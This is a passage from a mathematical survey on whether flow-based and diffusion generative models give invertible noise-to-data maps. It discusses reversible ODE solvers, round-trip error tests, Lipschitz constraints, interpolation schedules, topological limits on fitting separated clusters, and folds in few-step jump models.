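The tolerance limits only the estimated error of a step, and the inverse can magnify that error many times. The step sizes also depend on the starting point, so two neighbouring points may take different numbers of steps. The computed map can then jump by about the size of the solver error, which can leave small gaps or overlaps. Some programs choose one step size for a whole batch, so an image's noise point depends on the other images in the batch. *Contrastive Diffusion Alignment* (2025) lists batching,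 rounding and discretization among the small perturbations that can grow when one inverts a diffusion model.

In *ResNet After All?*, Ott, Katiyar and colleagues (2020) extended their work on classifiers with crossing trajectories to adaptive solvers. They trained models on CIFAR-10 with different tolerances and tested them with the same solver or a more accurate one. With loose tolerances, accuracy depended on the test solver. They point out that the solver's error estimate can be far too low where the velocity field is not smooth, and that training keeps changing the field, so nobody can choose a suitable tolerance in advance.

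Their remedy is to evaluate a batch every 50 training iterations with both the training solver and a more accurate one. If the two accuracies differ by more than 0.1, the program halves the step size. Otherwise, it increases it by 10 percent. On CIFAR-10, this took an average of 21.9 network evaluations per iteration and reached 55.0 percent accuracy. A search over fixed step sizes had placed the critical number of evaluations between 17 and 33, with 54.7 percent accuracy. The test detects dependence on the solver, but it doesn't prove that the computed map is one-to-one.

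### Algebraically reversible solvers

A solver is algebraically reversible if a formula recovers the previous state exactly from the current one, apart from rounding. One way to achieve this is the implicit midpoint rule,

y = x + h v((x + y)/2).

Swapping x and y and changing the sign of h gives the same equation, so the backward step exactly inverts the forward step. Let w be the midpoint of x and y. Then x = w − (h/2)v(w) and y = w + (h/2)v(w), and both are one-to-one functions of w if hL < 2. But the solver has to find y by iteration at every step, as with all Runge–Kutta methods that have this symmetry.

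Most recent designs avoid the iteration by carrying a second state. McCallum and Foster (2024), in *Efficient, Accurate and Stable Gradients for Neural ODEs*, show how to make any one-step solver reversible. With Euler's method, their step takes the pair (y, z) to (y′, z′), where

y′ = λy + (1 − λ)z + h v(z)

z′ = z + h v(y′).

Both states start at x₀, and λ is slightly below 1. To go back, we subtract h v(y′) from z′ to get z, then solve the first equation for y. This works for every velocity field and step size, because each equation changes one state by an amount we can recompute from the other. The method converges at the same rate as the solver it builds on but needs twice the computation per step.

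However, only the map between pairs is invertible. For example, one step with −3 tanh(x) and h = 0.5 from the starting points −1.288, 0 and 1.288 gives y′ = 0 in all three cases. Only z′, which keeps its starting value, distinguishes them. A user who encodes a photograph can reconstruct it exactly by keeping both states. But if a user generates an image and saves only y, the formula cannot recover its noise point, and two noise points may still give the same image.

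Reversibility also makes it hard to follow a contracting flow. In one dimension, each step of this method multiplies areas in the (y, z) plane by λ, so if one combination of y and z shrinks by more than that, another has to grow. McCallum and Foster prove that for dx/dt = αx with negative α, the Euler version decays to zero, as the true solution does, only if h|α| < 1 − λ. They recommend λ from 0.99 to 0.999. With α = −3 and λ = 0.99, steps have to be shorter than 0.0033. A smaller λ permits longer steps, but each backward step divides by λ. At λ = 0.99, this division alone can magnify a rounding error by a factor of about 23,000 over 1,000 steps.

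Older reversible solvers have no stable step size for any contracting field. One of them is reversible Heun, which *Rex* (2025) lists as having a convergence proof but no region of linear stability. Another kind of solver stores the last two positions. With equal steps, a simple version is

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ₋₁ + 2h v(xₙ),

which we can solve for xₙ₋₁. For v(x) = −3x and h = 0.25, its solutions are combinations of two sequences, one multiplied by 0.5 at each step and the other by −2. The first is close to the exact factor of 0.47. The second is an artefact, through which a rounding error doubles and changes sign at each step.

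### Inversion errors in image models

People edit photographs with diffusion models by encoding the picture into noise under a description of its contents, then decoding the noise under a new description. The usual sampler, DDIM, is Euler's method in rescaled coordinates, so running it backward gives only an approximate inverse. The two-position solver O-BELM removes this error, and it reduces to the formula above when the steps are equal in the rescaled coordinates. *Public Diffusion Models, Private Images* (2026) uses O-BELM for key-controlled image reconstruction, which needs an exact inverse.

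*Stable and Near-Reversible Diffusion ODE Solvers for Image Editing* (Barancikova, Shmelev and Salvi, 2026) compares exactly reversible solvers with EES on the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5. EES is an explicit Runge–Kutta method that is only nearly reversible but stays stable at much larger steps. Each solver was allowed 48 network evaluations per image. In reconstructions of 100 photographs, the errors of the exactly reversible solvers hardly depended on guidance, a setting that strengthens the influence of the text prompt. The errors of EES grew with guidance, but fine-tuning the model for smoother trajectories greatly reduced this growth.

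For editing, they used 700 images with small changes and another test on 140 images with mostly unrelated new descriptions:

| Solver | Exactly reversible | Background change in small edits (lower is better) | Match to the new text in large edits (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCallum–Foster with Euler | yes | 36.8 | 11.5 |
| EDICT | yes | 45.2 | 21.9 |
| BDIA | yes | 50.5 | 20.8 |
| Reversible Heun | yes | 52.5 | 20.1 |
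| Rex with midpoint | yes | 67.9 | 22.8 |
| O-BELM | yes | 75.2 | 22.2 |
| EES(2,7) | nearly | 62.5 | 23.7 |

The solver that best preserved the background in small edits performed worst on large ones. Barancikova and colleagues attribute the failures on large edits to numerical instability. The ranking only partly fits this explanation, because reversible Heun has no region of linear stability but scored higher than McCallum–Foster with Euler, which has one. But they used λ = 0.999, so that region covered only h|α| < 0.001.

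A reversible solver suits an application that must reproduce a given image exactly and can store the extra state. An ordinary solver with small steps is better for testing whether noise and images correspond one to one, because it approximates an invertible flow.

### Round trips from noise and from data

A round-trip test should use the same solver, step size, numerical precision and batch size as the application, since each can change the computed map. Let F be the computed map from noise to data and G its computed inverse. The round-trip error is |G(F(x)) − x| for a noise sample x and |F(G(y)) − y| for a data point y.

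The two errors can differ greatly. For the folding step of −3 tanh(x), the data point 0 goes back to 0 and forward to 0, with no error, but the noise point 1.288 goes to 0 and returns as 0, with an error of 1.288. Even without a fold, errors in the encoding are hard to detect from the decoded image when the flow is contracting. If F shrinks distances by a factor of 1,000, a noise point that is off by 0.1 still decodes to within 0.0001 of the right image.

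The test from noise is therefore the one that reveals collisions. But it covers only images the model generates, so real images need a separate test. For these, we can also encode each image with two step sizes and compare the resulting noise points. The largest errors matter more than the average, because a fold may affect only a small part of the noise.

### What a small round-trip error proves

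Suppose the round-trip error from noise is at most e at every point of a region. As with the reconstruction network of free-form flows, any two points in the region that collide are then at most 2e apart. This is because G returns the same point g for both, and each is at most e from g. The bound cannot be improved, because g may lie halfway between them. For example, an error of at most 0.001 throughout the region rules out collisions between points more than 0.002 apart, but not between closer ones.

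A local test can rule out the remaining collisions. By the inverse function theorem, a smooth F is one-to-one on a ball of radius s/M around a point. Here s is the smallest singular value of F's Jacobian matrix at that point, and M bounds how fast the matrix changes with distance. If 2e is less than s/M at every point of the region, no two points in the region collide, because any two that did would lie in one of these balls.

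The round-trip test checks only the points we sample, so it cannot show that every point would pass. If 1,000 random noise points pass, we can say with 95 percent confidence that less than about 0.3 percent of the noise fails. A fold that affects less noise than this can easily go undetected, and the result does not apply to inputs from a different distribution.

To bound the error over a whole region, we need enough test points that every point in the region is within a distance r of one of them. If G(F(x)) has Lipschitz constant K, the error anywhere in the region is at most the largest measured error plus (1 + K)r. For a unit square and r = 0.01, about 5,000 points are enough. Images would require far too many points to test, because the number grows exponentially with the dimension.

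### Halve the step size

Repeating the test with half the step size shows whether the error comes from the solver. For dx/dt = −3x over one unit of time, the round-trip error of Euler's method, relative to the starting value, is

- 96 percent with h = 1/4,
- 70 percent with h = 1/8,
- 44 percent with h = 1/16,
- 25 percent with h = 1/32,
- 13 percent with h = 1/64.

Only the last few errors come close to halving each time, as they should for Euler's method. For the classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method on a smooth field, halving the step size should eventually reduce the round-trip error by a factor of about 32. The forward solution's error falls only by a factor of 16, but in a round trip the leading errors of the forward and backward steps cancel. If the round-trip error stops falling, rounding is the likely cause, and repeating the test in higher precision should lower the level at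 which it stops.

A solver can pass the test at a large step size and fail at a smaller one. Ott and colleagues construct a velocity field in the plane that moves points to the right and bends their paths only where the horizontal coordinate is between 1 and 2. Euler steps of length 1 from the vertical axis jump over this strip, so no trajectories cross. Steps of length 1/2 land in the middle of the strip, where the step adds 0.25/y to the height y. Points that start at heights 0.25 and 1 therefore both reach height 1.25 and stay together. The crossings disappear again when the steps are small enough. We therefore need to test several successive halvings of the step size, or check the condition hm < 1, which then also holds for all smaller steps.

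### Test beyond the data and search for failures

Behrmann and colleagues show that the result of a round-trip test depends heavily on the choice of inputs. They tested the Glow model described earlier and a Residual Flow, both trained on CIFAR-10. Glow's affine coupling layers leave some coordinates unchanged and use them to scale and shift the others, while every layer of a Residual Flow is the identity plus a contraction. The researchers measured reconstruction errors on CIFAR-10 and on 10,000 inputs from each of several other sources.

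| Input | Glow: reconstructions that overflowed | Glow: mean error of the rest | Residual Flow: mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.00006 | 0.029 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0% | 0.00006 | 0.073 |
| Photographs of places | 24.9% | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Textures | 37.0% | 0.078 | 0.020 |
| Gaussian noise | 100% | none left | 0.007 |

The Residual Flow never overflowed, but its mean error on CIFAR-10 was about 460 times that of Glow. A test on familiar images alone would therefore have favoured Glow, even though it fails on other inputs. The two models differ in stability because Glow's affine coupling layers have no bound on distortion that holds for all inputs, while the Residual Flow's layers have one in both directions.

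Glow also failed without unfamiliar inputs. When Behrmann and colleagues trained a model with affine layers on photographs of faces, some of the images it generated contained invalid pixel values, although the training loss had shown no sign of the problem.

An image classifier with invertible affine layers reached 89.07 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its reconstructions overflowed. The smallest singular value of its Jacobian was about 2 × 10⁻¹² and the condition number 9 × 10¹⁴. A version whose layers only shift coordinates had similar accuracy, 89.73 percent, with a smallest singular value of 0.06 and a mean reconstruction error of 0.043. Measuring the extreme singular values can therefore reveal a failure that is not apparent from accuracy. For a CNF, these singular values should be measured on the map the solver computes, at noise points, data points and inputs from other distributions.

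Random inputs may still miss the worst cases, so the last test is to search for them. Behrmann and colleagues changed the pixels of training photographs of faces in 200 small steps, each in the direction that increased the reconstruction error. The changes stayed within the rounding range of the pixel values, so the altered images were still valid training inputs and looked the same. Two models with affine layers produced invalid reconstructions, including one whose scaling factors were limited to between 0.5 and 1. The Residual Flow had only moderate errors, which disappeared when its inverse ran for more iterations.

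For a CNF, we can do the same with |G(F(x)) − x| over the noise points, or search directly for two points x and y that stay a minimum distance apart while |F(x) − F(y)| shrinks to zero. It helps to start where the smallest singular value is low or where hm exceeds 1. For −3 tanh(x) with h = 0.5, the search can find the pair 0 and 1.288.

If the search finds a collision, the computed map is not one-to-one, and repeating the search with smaller steps shows whether the solver caused the collision. If the search finds none, the map may still not be one-to-one, because the search may have stopped at a local optimum. Proving that the map is one-to-one requires a bound such as hm < 1 or an exhaustive method. An Euler step of a ReLU network is itself a ReLU network, so Cui and colleagues' exact search works when the network is small. One can train larger networks with a penalty that lowers the Lipschitz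 constant, which also permits larger steps.

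## Limit the Lipschitz constant and weigh the cost

A velocity field with a lower Lipschitz constant L allows longer solver steps and a more accurate inverse. But a low constant restricts which data distributions the flow can reproduce. Some methods guarantee a bound on L for every input, while others only lower an average over the training samples.

### A bound on every layer

Spectral normalization divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, so no linear map in the network lengthens any vector. If the activations never increase distances either, L is at most 1, and multiplying the network's output by a positive number c changes this bound to c. The bound holds even far from the training data. Power iteration approaches the singular value from below, so a strict guarantee needs a small safety margin. Dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant, so it needs separate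 treatment.

The product of the layers' largest singular values is usually a loose upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer multiplies two coordinates by 1 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 1. Each layer has a largest singular value of 1, so the product bound is 1. But together the layers multiply both coordinates by 0.1, so the bound is ten times too high. A network trained under this bound may be able to reach only a fraction of the Lipschitz constant it is allowed.

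### Penalties during training

Finlay, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train Your Neural ODE*, added two penalties to FFJORD's likelihood loss:

λ₁ ∫ |v|² dt + λ₂ ∫ ‖A‖² dt.

Here A is the Jacobian matrix of v, ‖A‖² is the sum of its squared entries, and the integrals follow the trajectories of the training examples. The first term is the kinetic energy, which is smallest when points travel in straight lines at constant speed. The second discourages steep slopes in v, since ‖A‖ is never smaller than the largest singular value of A. This term takes almost no extra computation because the program already computes εᵀA for the random estimate of the divergence, and the expected value of |εᵀA|² is ‖A‖².

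On CIFAR-10, the penalties cut the training time on one GPU from 91 to 32 hours, while the score went from 3.36 to 3.38 bits per dimension. On MNIST, the time fell from 69 to 24 hours and the score stayed at 0.97. Finlay and colleagues also found that the adaptive solver evaluated the network more often as ‖A‖ grew. With fixed steps and no penalty, training on MNIST failed after nearly 50 epochs, just as ‖A‖ became large. Either penalty alone kept ‖A‖ under control.

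Neither penalty bounds L, because both are averages over training trajectories. If one trajectory in a thousand meets a slope of 10, it adds only 0.1 to the average squared slope, the same as a slope of about 0.32 on every trajectory would. Finlay and colleagues point out that the kinetic penalty can leave the map irregular on images unlike the training data, which is one reason they added the Jacobian term.

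In OT-Flow, Onken and colleagues used the kinetic penalty together with a condition on the potential Φ, the function whose negative gradient is the velocity:

∫ |∂Φ/∂t − ½|∇Φ|²| dt.

If this integral is zero along all trajectories, the velocity satisfies the multidimensional Burgers equation and every point moves in a straight line at constant speed. They compared their model with FFJORD and with RNODE, Finlay and colleagues' penalized version. The table gives the error for round trips that start from data.

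| Data | Model | Network evaluations per training solution | Test loss (lower is better) | Round-trip error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas sensors, 8 dimensions | OT-Flow | 40 | −9.20 | 0.00018 |
| | RNODE | 200 | −11.10 | 0.000025 |
| | FFJORD | 475 | −10.69 | 0.000018 |
| Particle collisions, 21 dimensions | OT-Flow | 48 | 17.32 | 0.000003 |
| | RNODE | 400 | 16.37 | 0.000019 |
| | FFJORD | 770 | 16.13 | 0.000030 |

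On both data sets, OT-Flow needed far fewer evaluations than FFJORD but had a somewhat worse likelihood. Its round-trip error was ten times FFJORD's on the gas data and a tenth of FFJORD's on the collision data, so straighter trajectories did not reliably give a more accurate inverse. OT-Flow also had fewer parameters and computed the exact trace, so the results do not reflect straighter trajectories alone.

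These results date from when people trained CNFs by maximum likelihood. Many velocity fields produce the same likelihood, so a penalty can select a smoother one with little loss of likelihood. The flow matching loss, however, has a single minimizer, the marginal velocity, and a penalty pulls the network away from it. Getting a smoother target requires changing the training paths.

### Schedules that even out the slope

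Straight trajectories can require a steep velocity field v. Suppose each point x₀ of standard Gaussian noise on a line moves at constant speed to 0.01x₀ between t = 0 and t = 1. The slope of v is −0.99/(1 − 0.99t), which is about −1 at the start and −99 at the end. If the points follow the same paths but slow down so that the distances between them shrink in proportion to 0.01ᵗ, the slope stays at ln 0.01 ≈ −4.6.

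*Optimal Scheduling of Dynamic Transport* (Tsimpos, Ren and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem for points that move in straight lines from x to T(x), where T is a smooth map on a bounded convex region and its Jacobian matrix is symmetric and positive definite. A schedule τ(t) rises from 0 to 1 and sets how far along its line each point is at time t. It multiplies both the velocity and L by τ′(t). The integral ∫L dt does not change, because the schedule only changes how quickly the flow passes through the same stages. The maximum of L over one unit of time is at least this integral, and equals it if L is constant.

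If T stretches distances by a factor of 100 where it stretches them most, and shrinks them by a factor of 100 where it shrinks them most, L peaks at 99 without a schedule and stays at 7.8 throughout with the best one. The best schedule has a closed formula that needs only the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the Jacobian matrix of T. These are unknown before training, so Tsimpos and colleagues suggest estimating them from a trained flow and repeating the procedure, but they have not tested this. The drawback of using the schedule is that a single Euler step no longer follows the trajectories exactly.

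Chen, Vanden-Eijnden and Xu (2025), in *Lipschitz-Guided Design of Interpolation Schedules in Generative Models*, work with independent noise and data and with training paths of the form

xₜ = α(t)x₀ + β(t)x₁,

where α falls from 1 to 0 and β rises from 0 to 1. They choose α and β to minimize the average squared size of the velocity's Jacobian matrix, measured by its largest singular value. For Gaussian data on a line with standard deviation s, the best choice makes the standard deviation of xₜ equal to sᵗ, and the slope is then ln s at all times. With s = 0.01, the steepest slope falls from about −50 under the usual schedule to −4.6.

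One can apply a new schedule to a network trained with the usual one. Write c = α + β and r = β/c. Then xₜ is c times the position (1 − r)x₀ + r x₁ on the straight path, so the new velocity is

(c′/c)x + c r′ v(x/c, r),

where v is the trained field and a prime denotes a time derivative. This is equivalent to the transfer formula in the paper. The new trajectories are the old ones, with a different timing and multiplied by c. Since c equals 1 at both ends, the exact flow map from noise to data stays the same. A schedule can therefore reduce solver error, but it can't repair a badly conditioned flow map.

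The schedule can have a large effect on sampling. In one test, the data formed two clusters in 1,000 dimensions, with 30 and 70 percent of the probability, and the velocity was known exactly. With β = t and two, three and four Runge–Kutta steps, the smaller cluster received 0, 3 and 9 percent of the samples. All points first move toward the overall mean of the data, which lies on the larger cluster's side, and long steps carry nearly all of them there. With the new schedule, which starts slowly, the smaller cluster received 42, 26 and 27 percent. However, the test measured only these shares. By the schedule's formula, β is still about 0.08 at t = 0.999, where the solver stops, so nearly all the outward movement would come after that. In simulations of turbulent fluids, where a network had learned the velocity under the usual schedule, switching schedules gave more accurate fine-scale statistics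 for the same number of steps.

*Distribution estimation via Flow Matching with Lipschitz guarantees* (2025) shows that the width of the conditional paths largely determines the Lipschitz constant, but that no width gives a global bound without assumptions on the data. For schedules that add extra noise along the way and then remove it, *Lipschitz regularity in Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (2026) separates a phase of increasing noise, when the flow may push points apart, from a later phase, when removing the noise pulls them together and makes the inverse magnify errors.

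### The price of two clusters

Let the noise be standard Gaussian on a line, and let the data consist of two equal Gaussian clusters at −m and m, each with standard deviation s. The flow map T is then the increasing map from one distribution to the other, and by symmetry T(0) = 0. The noise density at 0 is 1/√(2π), and the data density there is

exp(−m²/(2s²)) / (s√(2π)).

The change-of-variables formula makes the slope of T the ratio of the two:

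T′(0) = s exp(m²/(2s²)).

Since the flow stretches distances by at most exp(∫L dt), the integral of L must be at least the logarithm of this slope. For s = 0.5:

| Distance m of each cluster from 0 | Slope of the map at 0 | Smallest possible ∫L dt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1,490 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10⁷ | 17.3 |
| 4 | 3.9 × 10¹³ | 31.3 |

A velocity network with spectral normalization in every layer and no output factor has ∫L dt ≤ 1, far below the 7.3 required for an exact match at m = 2. Its flow stretches distances by at most e ≈ 2.72. If half of the samples land on each side of 0, all noise points within 1/2.72 ≈ 0.37 of the centre end up between −1 and 1. These points make up 29 percent of the noise, but only 2.3 percent of the data lies in that interval. With ∫L dt = 4.6, the same calculation requires at least 0.8 percent of the noise to end up there, which is below the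 data's 2.3 percent. A flow with a value somewhat below 7.3 may therefore be hard to distinguish from an exact match by its samples.

The ideal flow can reach the minimum, log exp(m²/2) = m²/2. For equal clusters with s = 1 and a schedule satisfying α² + β² = 1, the formula of Chen, Vanden-Eijnden and Xu gives the velocity β′m tanh(βmx). Its steepest slope is m²ββ′, which integrates over time to m²/2 for every increasing β.

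Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, extend the bound to any number of dimensions and to maps that need not be invertible. If the clusters have centres a distance D apart and probabilities λ and 1 − λ, a map from standard Gaussian noise must have a Lipschitz constant of at least

s exp(D²/(8s²) − z²/2),

where z is the point below which a standard Gaussian variable falls with probability λ. For equal clusters, z = 0, and with D = 2m this is the formula above. If one of the clusters at ±2 has only 10 percent of the probability, the bound falls from 1,490 to about 656.

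The proof uses the plane halfway between the clusters. The noise points that the map sends to this plane form a surface that divides the noise into parts with probabilities λ and 1 − λ. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a thin layer around this surface holds at least as much probability as an equally thin layer around a flat surface that divides the noise in the same proportions. The data has very little probability near the plane, so the map must spread the layer over a long distance.

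When the data lies on two separate pieces with an empty gap of width D between them, no finite Lipschitz constant K is enough. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For pieces of equal probability, Salmona and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the output and the data is at least

Φ(D/(2K)) − ½,

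where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. With D = 2 and K = 2.72 this is 0.14, and with K = 100 it is 0.004.

In experiments on two clusters with standard deviation 1, centred at −10 and 10, a variational autoencoder (VAE), which generates data in one pass through a decoder network, filled much of the gap with samples. A GAN left the gap nearly empty but missed parts of the clusters. When spectral normalization limited the GAN's Lipschitz constant to at most 1, its samples concentrated in one cluster and missed the other. A diffusion model reproduced both clusters using a network with a much lower Lipschitz constant. Salmona and colleagues suggest this is probably because sampling applies the network many times, so the complete map can be far steeper than the network. A CNF has the same advantage. The complete map for these clusters needs a slope of e⁵⁰ ≈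 5 × 10²¹, but the velocity field's Lipschitz constant L only has to satisfy ∫L dt ≥ 50. On noisy images of a 3 and a 7, the diffusion model again separated the clusters, though in the wrong proportions.

Tsimpos and colleagues estimate that a good schedule lets the peak of L grow only like the logarithm of the distance between clusters. They assume that T stretches distances by at most a factor proportional to this separation, which is plausible if the data density stays well above zero in the gap. Gaussian clusters violate this assumption, and for them ∫L dt grows like the square of the separation under any schedule. At m = 2 and s = 0.5, the centres are only 4 apart, but the slope of T reaches 1,490.

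### What a homeomorphism cannot change

The support of a distribution is the smallest closed set that contains all of its probability. If the exact flow is a homeomorphism, it preserves several features of the support:

- **The number of pieces.** A continuous map sends a connected set to a connected set, so no flow can split one disc of noise into two separate discs.
- **The dimension.** No homeomorphism turns a region of the plane into a curve. A flow can approach a curve by squeezing the region, but the smallest singular value of its Jacobian matrix then goes to zero.
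- **Holes.** In a disc, any loop can shrink to a point. In a ring, a loop around the hole can't, so no homeomorphism takes a disc to a ring.

The support of Gaussian noise is the whole space, and it remains so after any homeomorphism of the space. The flow can therefore only make the density in a gap or hole very small. Salmona and colleagues recount a 2020 result by Cornish and colleagues that as an invertible flow gets closer to data on disconnected pieces, the Lipschitz constant of its noise-to-data map must go to infinity.

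Opening a hole in the plane can require less stretching than opening a gap on a line. Suppose that at most 0.1 percent of the samples may fall within distance 1 of the origin. In the plane, a map that treats all directions alike has to stretch the central disc of noise from radius 0.045 to radius 1, a factor of 22. On a line, the map has to stretch the interval from −0.00125 to 0.00125 to cover −1 to 1, a factor of about 800. The factor is smaller in the plane because a small disc contains much less probability than an interval of the same radius, so the disc that holds 0.1 percent of the noise has a larger radius to begin with.

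### Remedies and what they give up

*Augmented Neural ODEs* proposes adding extra coordinates that start at zero. A flow can then compute any Lipschitz function f, because the velocity (0, f(x)) moves the point (x, 0) to (x, f(x)) in one unit of time. This lets the model fold space, or separate a disc from a ring around it by lifting the disc out of the plane. The flow in the larger space is still invertible. But if we discard x and keep only f(x), two starting points can give the same output, and computing the output's density involves integrating over the discarded coordinates.

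Fitting two separate clusters still requires a large Lipschitz constant when the flow has extra dimensions. Dropping the extra coordinates is continuous and never increases distances, so a connected support still maps to a connected set, and the bound by Salmona and colleagues holds for noise of any dimension.

A mixture of two flows can model clusters at −2 and 2 with s = 0.5 by picking one of the maps −2 + 0.5x and 2 + 0.5x at random. Each map halves all distances, so its flow needs only ∫L dt = 0.69 instead of 7.3. The density is the average of the two maps' densities, so computing it requires solving each flow backward once. However, every data point has two possible noise points, so the encoding is no longer unique. Another option is to use noise that has two clusters. One map is then enough and the encoding stays unique, but we have to choose or learn the positions and proportions of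 the noise clusters.

**Added noise.** If the clusters at ±2 have s = 0.1, ∫L dt must be at least 198. Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.49 to the data widens them to s = 0.5 and lowers the requirement to 7.3, but the model then learns clusters five times too wide. Salmona and colleagues report that Cornish and colleagues instead add randomness inside the model. In general, the output then depends on further random draws as well as the starting point, and computing the exact density means averaging over all these draws.

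Salmona and colleagues also describe a method for GANs that discards samples where the generator's Jacobian matrix is large, since these tend to lie between clusters. The same method would suit a flow, because the map stays one-to-one on the noise that remains. The density of the accepted samples is the old density divided by the acceptance rate. In the example with ∫L dt ≤ 1, emptying the interval from −1 to 1 would require discarding at least 29 percent of the samples.

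### Why universality theorems do not remove the price

Several theorems state that invertible networks are universal, meaning that they can approximate any member of a large class as closely as we like. What this implies depends on how the theorem measures closeness. Teshima, Ishikawa and colleagues, in *Coupling-based Invertible Neural Networks Are Universal Diffeomorphism Approximators*, distinguish these cases:

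- Uniform approximation makes the largest error on a given bounded, closed region small.
- Lᵖ approximation makes an average error small, so the network may still be far off in a small part of the region.
- Distributional approximation requires only that the output distributions converge to the data distribution, in the sense that averages of every bounded continuous function converge.

Networks of affine coupling layers, the type used in Glow, can provably approximate every twice continuously differentiable diffeomorphism in the Lᵖ sense, provided its domain can be smoothly deformed into the whole space. They can therefore also approximate every data distribution in the distributional sense, including data on separate pieces or on a lower-dimensional surface.

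This doesn't contradict the topological limits. Consider the maps

Tₙ(x) = tanh(nx) + x/n.

Each Tₙ is a diffeomorphism of the line. As n grows, the output for Gaussian noise approaches a distribution with half of its probability at −1 and half at 1. But the slope at 0 is n + 1/n, and far from 0 the inverse stretches distances by almost n, so any flow that produces Tₙ needs ∫L dt of at least ln n. The theorem allows invertible maps to approach a limit that isn't invertible, and it doesn't bound their Lipschitz constants. If we fix a maximum for ∫L dt, we lose universality.

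*Universal approximation property of invertible neural networks* (Ishikawa, Teshima and colleagues, 2022) proves that networks composed of neural ODEs and affine maps are universal for the same broad class of diffeomorphisms. The affine maps matter because they can flip orientation, which no flow can do. An approximation can be close to the target map while its derivatives are far off, as in the earlier sine example. For some coupling architectures, Ishikawa and colleagues prove that the derivatives converge too. Under suitable assumptions, the output distribution then converges in total variation.

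The proof for neural ODEs uses the group of diffeomorphisms that fix every point outside some bounded region. Herman, Thurston, Epstein and Mather proved that this group's only normal subgroups are itself and the one containing only the identity. The flow maps of time-independent velocity fields in this group generate a subgroup, which is normal because a flow map remains a flow map after a change of coordinates. This subgroup contains more than the identity, so it is the whole group, and every diffeomorphism in the group is a composition of finitely many flow maps.

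### One time-independent field is not enough

A single flow map of a time-independent field may not suffice. Take the map of the plane

(x, y) → (−2x, −y/2).

The map has determinant 1, so it preserves orientation. Suppose it were the time-1 flow map of a time-independent field with unique trajectories. It would then commute with the flow map at any other time, since flowing for 0.3 and then 1 is the same as flowing for 1 and then 0.3. The origin is the map's only fixed point, so the flow must keep it fixed at all times. The flow must also map the horizontal axis to itself, because the axis consists of exactly the points that approach the origin under repeated application of the inverse map. A point on the positive half of the axis can't reach the negative half without passing through the origin, and uniqueness rules that out because the origin is its own trajectory. But the map sends (1,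 0) to (−2, 0), which is a contradiction.

Applying two time-independent fields in succession produces the map. The first rotates the plane by a half turn, taking (x, y) to (−x, −y), and the second doubles the horizontal coordinate and halves the vertical one.

Rouhvarzi and Kratsios, in *Incremental Generation is Necessity and Sufficient for Universality in Flow-Based Modelling*, prove that such exceptions are typical. They study orientation-preserving homeomorphisms that move points only inside a cube of dimension two or more, and measure the distance between two maps by their largest difference. Flow maps of single time-independent neural ODEs are nowhere dense among these homeomorphisms, so every neighbourhood of any homeomorphism contains a smaller neighbourhood with no such flow map. Using larger networks or other Lipschitz activations doesn't change this. But composing a fixed number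 of flow maps, which depends only on the dimension, is enough to approximate every homeomorphism in the class.

The usual CNF avoids this restriction because it takes time as an input and can therefore run several fields one after another. Rouhvarzi and Kratsios require the approximation to be close at every point of the cube, so the theorem in *Autonomous Flows* about finite sets of points still holds for a single time-independent field.

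## Check few-step maps trained to imitate a flow

Even with a smooth velocity field, a solver may need hundreds of network evaluations per sample. A few-step map replaces them with a few large jumps, and the Cauchy–Lipschitz theorem does not guarantee that these jumps are invertible.

### Jumps with an average velocity

Suppose a trajectory x(τ) is at x at time s. Its average velocity until time t is

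u(x, s, t) = (1/(t − s)) ∫ₛᵗ v(x(τ), τ) dτ.

(With three arguments, u stands for this average and not for the marginal velocity.) If a network computes u, a single evaluation takes the point from time s to time t:

X(x, s, t) = x + (t − s) u(x, s, t).

Computing the integral for every training example would bring the solver back. Geng, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling*, avoid this by multiplying the definition by t − s and differentiating along the trajectory. With respect to the starting time s, this gives

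u = v + (t − s) du/ds, where du/ds = ∂u/∂s + (∇u)v.

The loss is the squared difference between the two sides. The program computes the right side from the network's current derivatives, holds it fixed during the update, and uses x₁ − x₀ in place of v, as flow matching does. The extra derivative adds less than 20 percent to the training time. The resulting model, MeanFlow, generates an image in one network evaluation and reached an FID of 3.43 on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

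Shortcut models use a different condition, which is that one long jump must end where two half-length jumps end. With r halfway between s and t,

u(x, s, t) = ½ [u(x, s, r) + u(X(x, s, r), r, t)].

A map that sends every point to the same place also satisfies this rule, so the network must also match the velocity field as the jump length goes to zero. Shortcut models add the flow matching loss for this reason. *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (Ai, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with this addition, X is the flow map of v if either condition holds exactly at all points and times. The jumps are then invertible whenever v is Lipschitz.

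### What an imperfect jump can do

A trained network satisfies these conditions only approximately. The Jacobian matrix of its jump is

I + (t − s)∇u,

and its determinant can be zero or negative. Take v(x) = −3x on a line and a single jump from time 0 to time 1. The exact average velocity is −0.950x, so the jump multiplies every distance by 0.050. If the network's slope is 6 percent too steep, it is −1.007, and the jump has slope −0.007. When this happens on only part of the line, the jump folds. The same 6 percent error in a velocity field would be harmless, since the flow would multiply distances by e⁻³·¹⁸ ≈ 0.042 instead of 0.050.

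Errors that hardly move the samples can also cause folds. In the earlier example, the exact flow leaves every point in place and the network outputs 0.01 sin(1000x). The flow was still invertible when this output was used as a velocity field. If the output is instead used as an average velocity, the jump is x + 0.01 sin(1000x). This moves no sample more than 0.01, but its slope ranges from −9 to 11 and is negative on about 47 percent of the line.

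Shorter jumps reduce the risk of a fold. Like an Euler step, a jump is one-to-one if its length t − s times the Lipschitz constant of u is below 1. In the sine example, eleven equal jumps would satisfy this condition. But neither the MeanFlow loss nor the shortcut loss includes a determinant or a comparison of different starting points, so neither rules out a fold.

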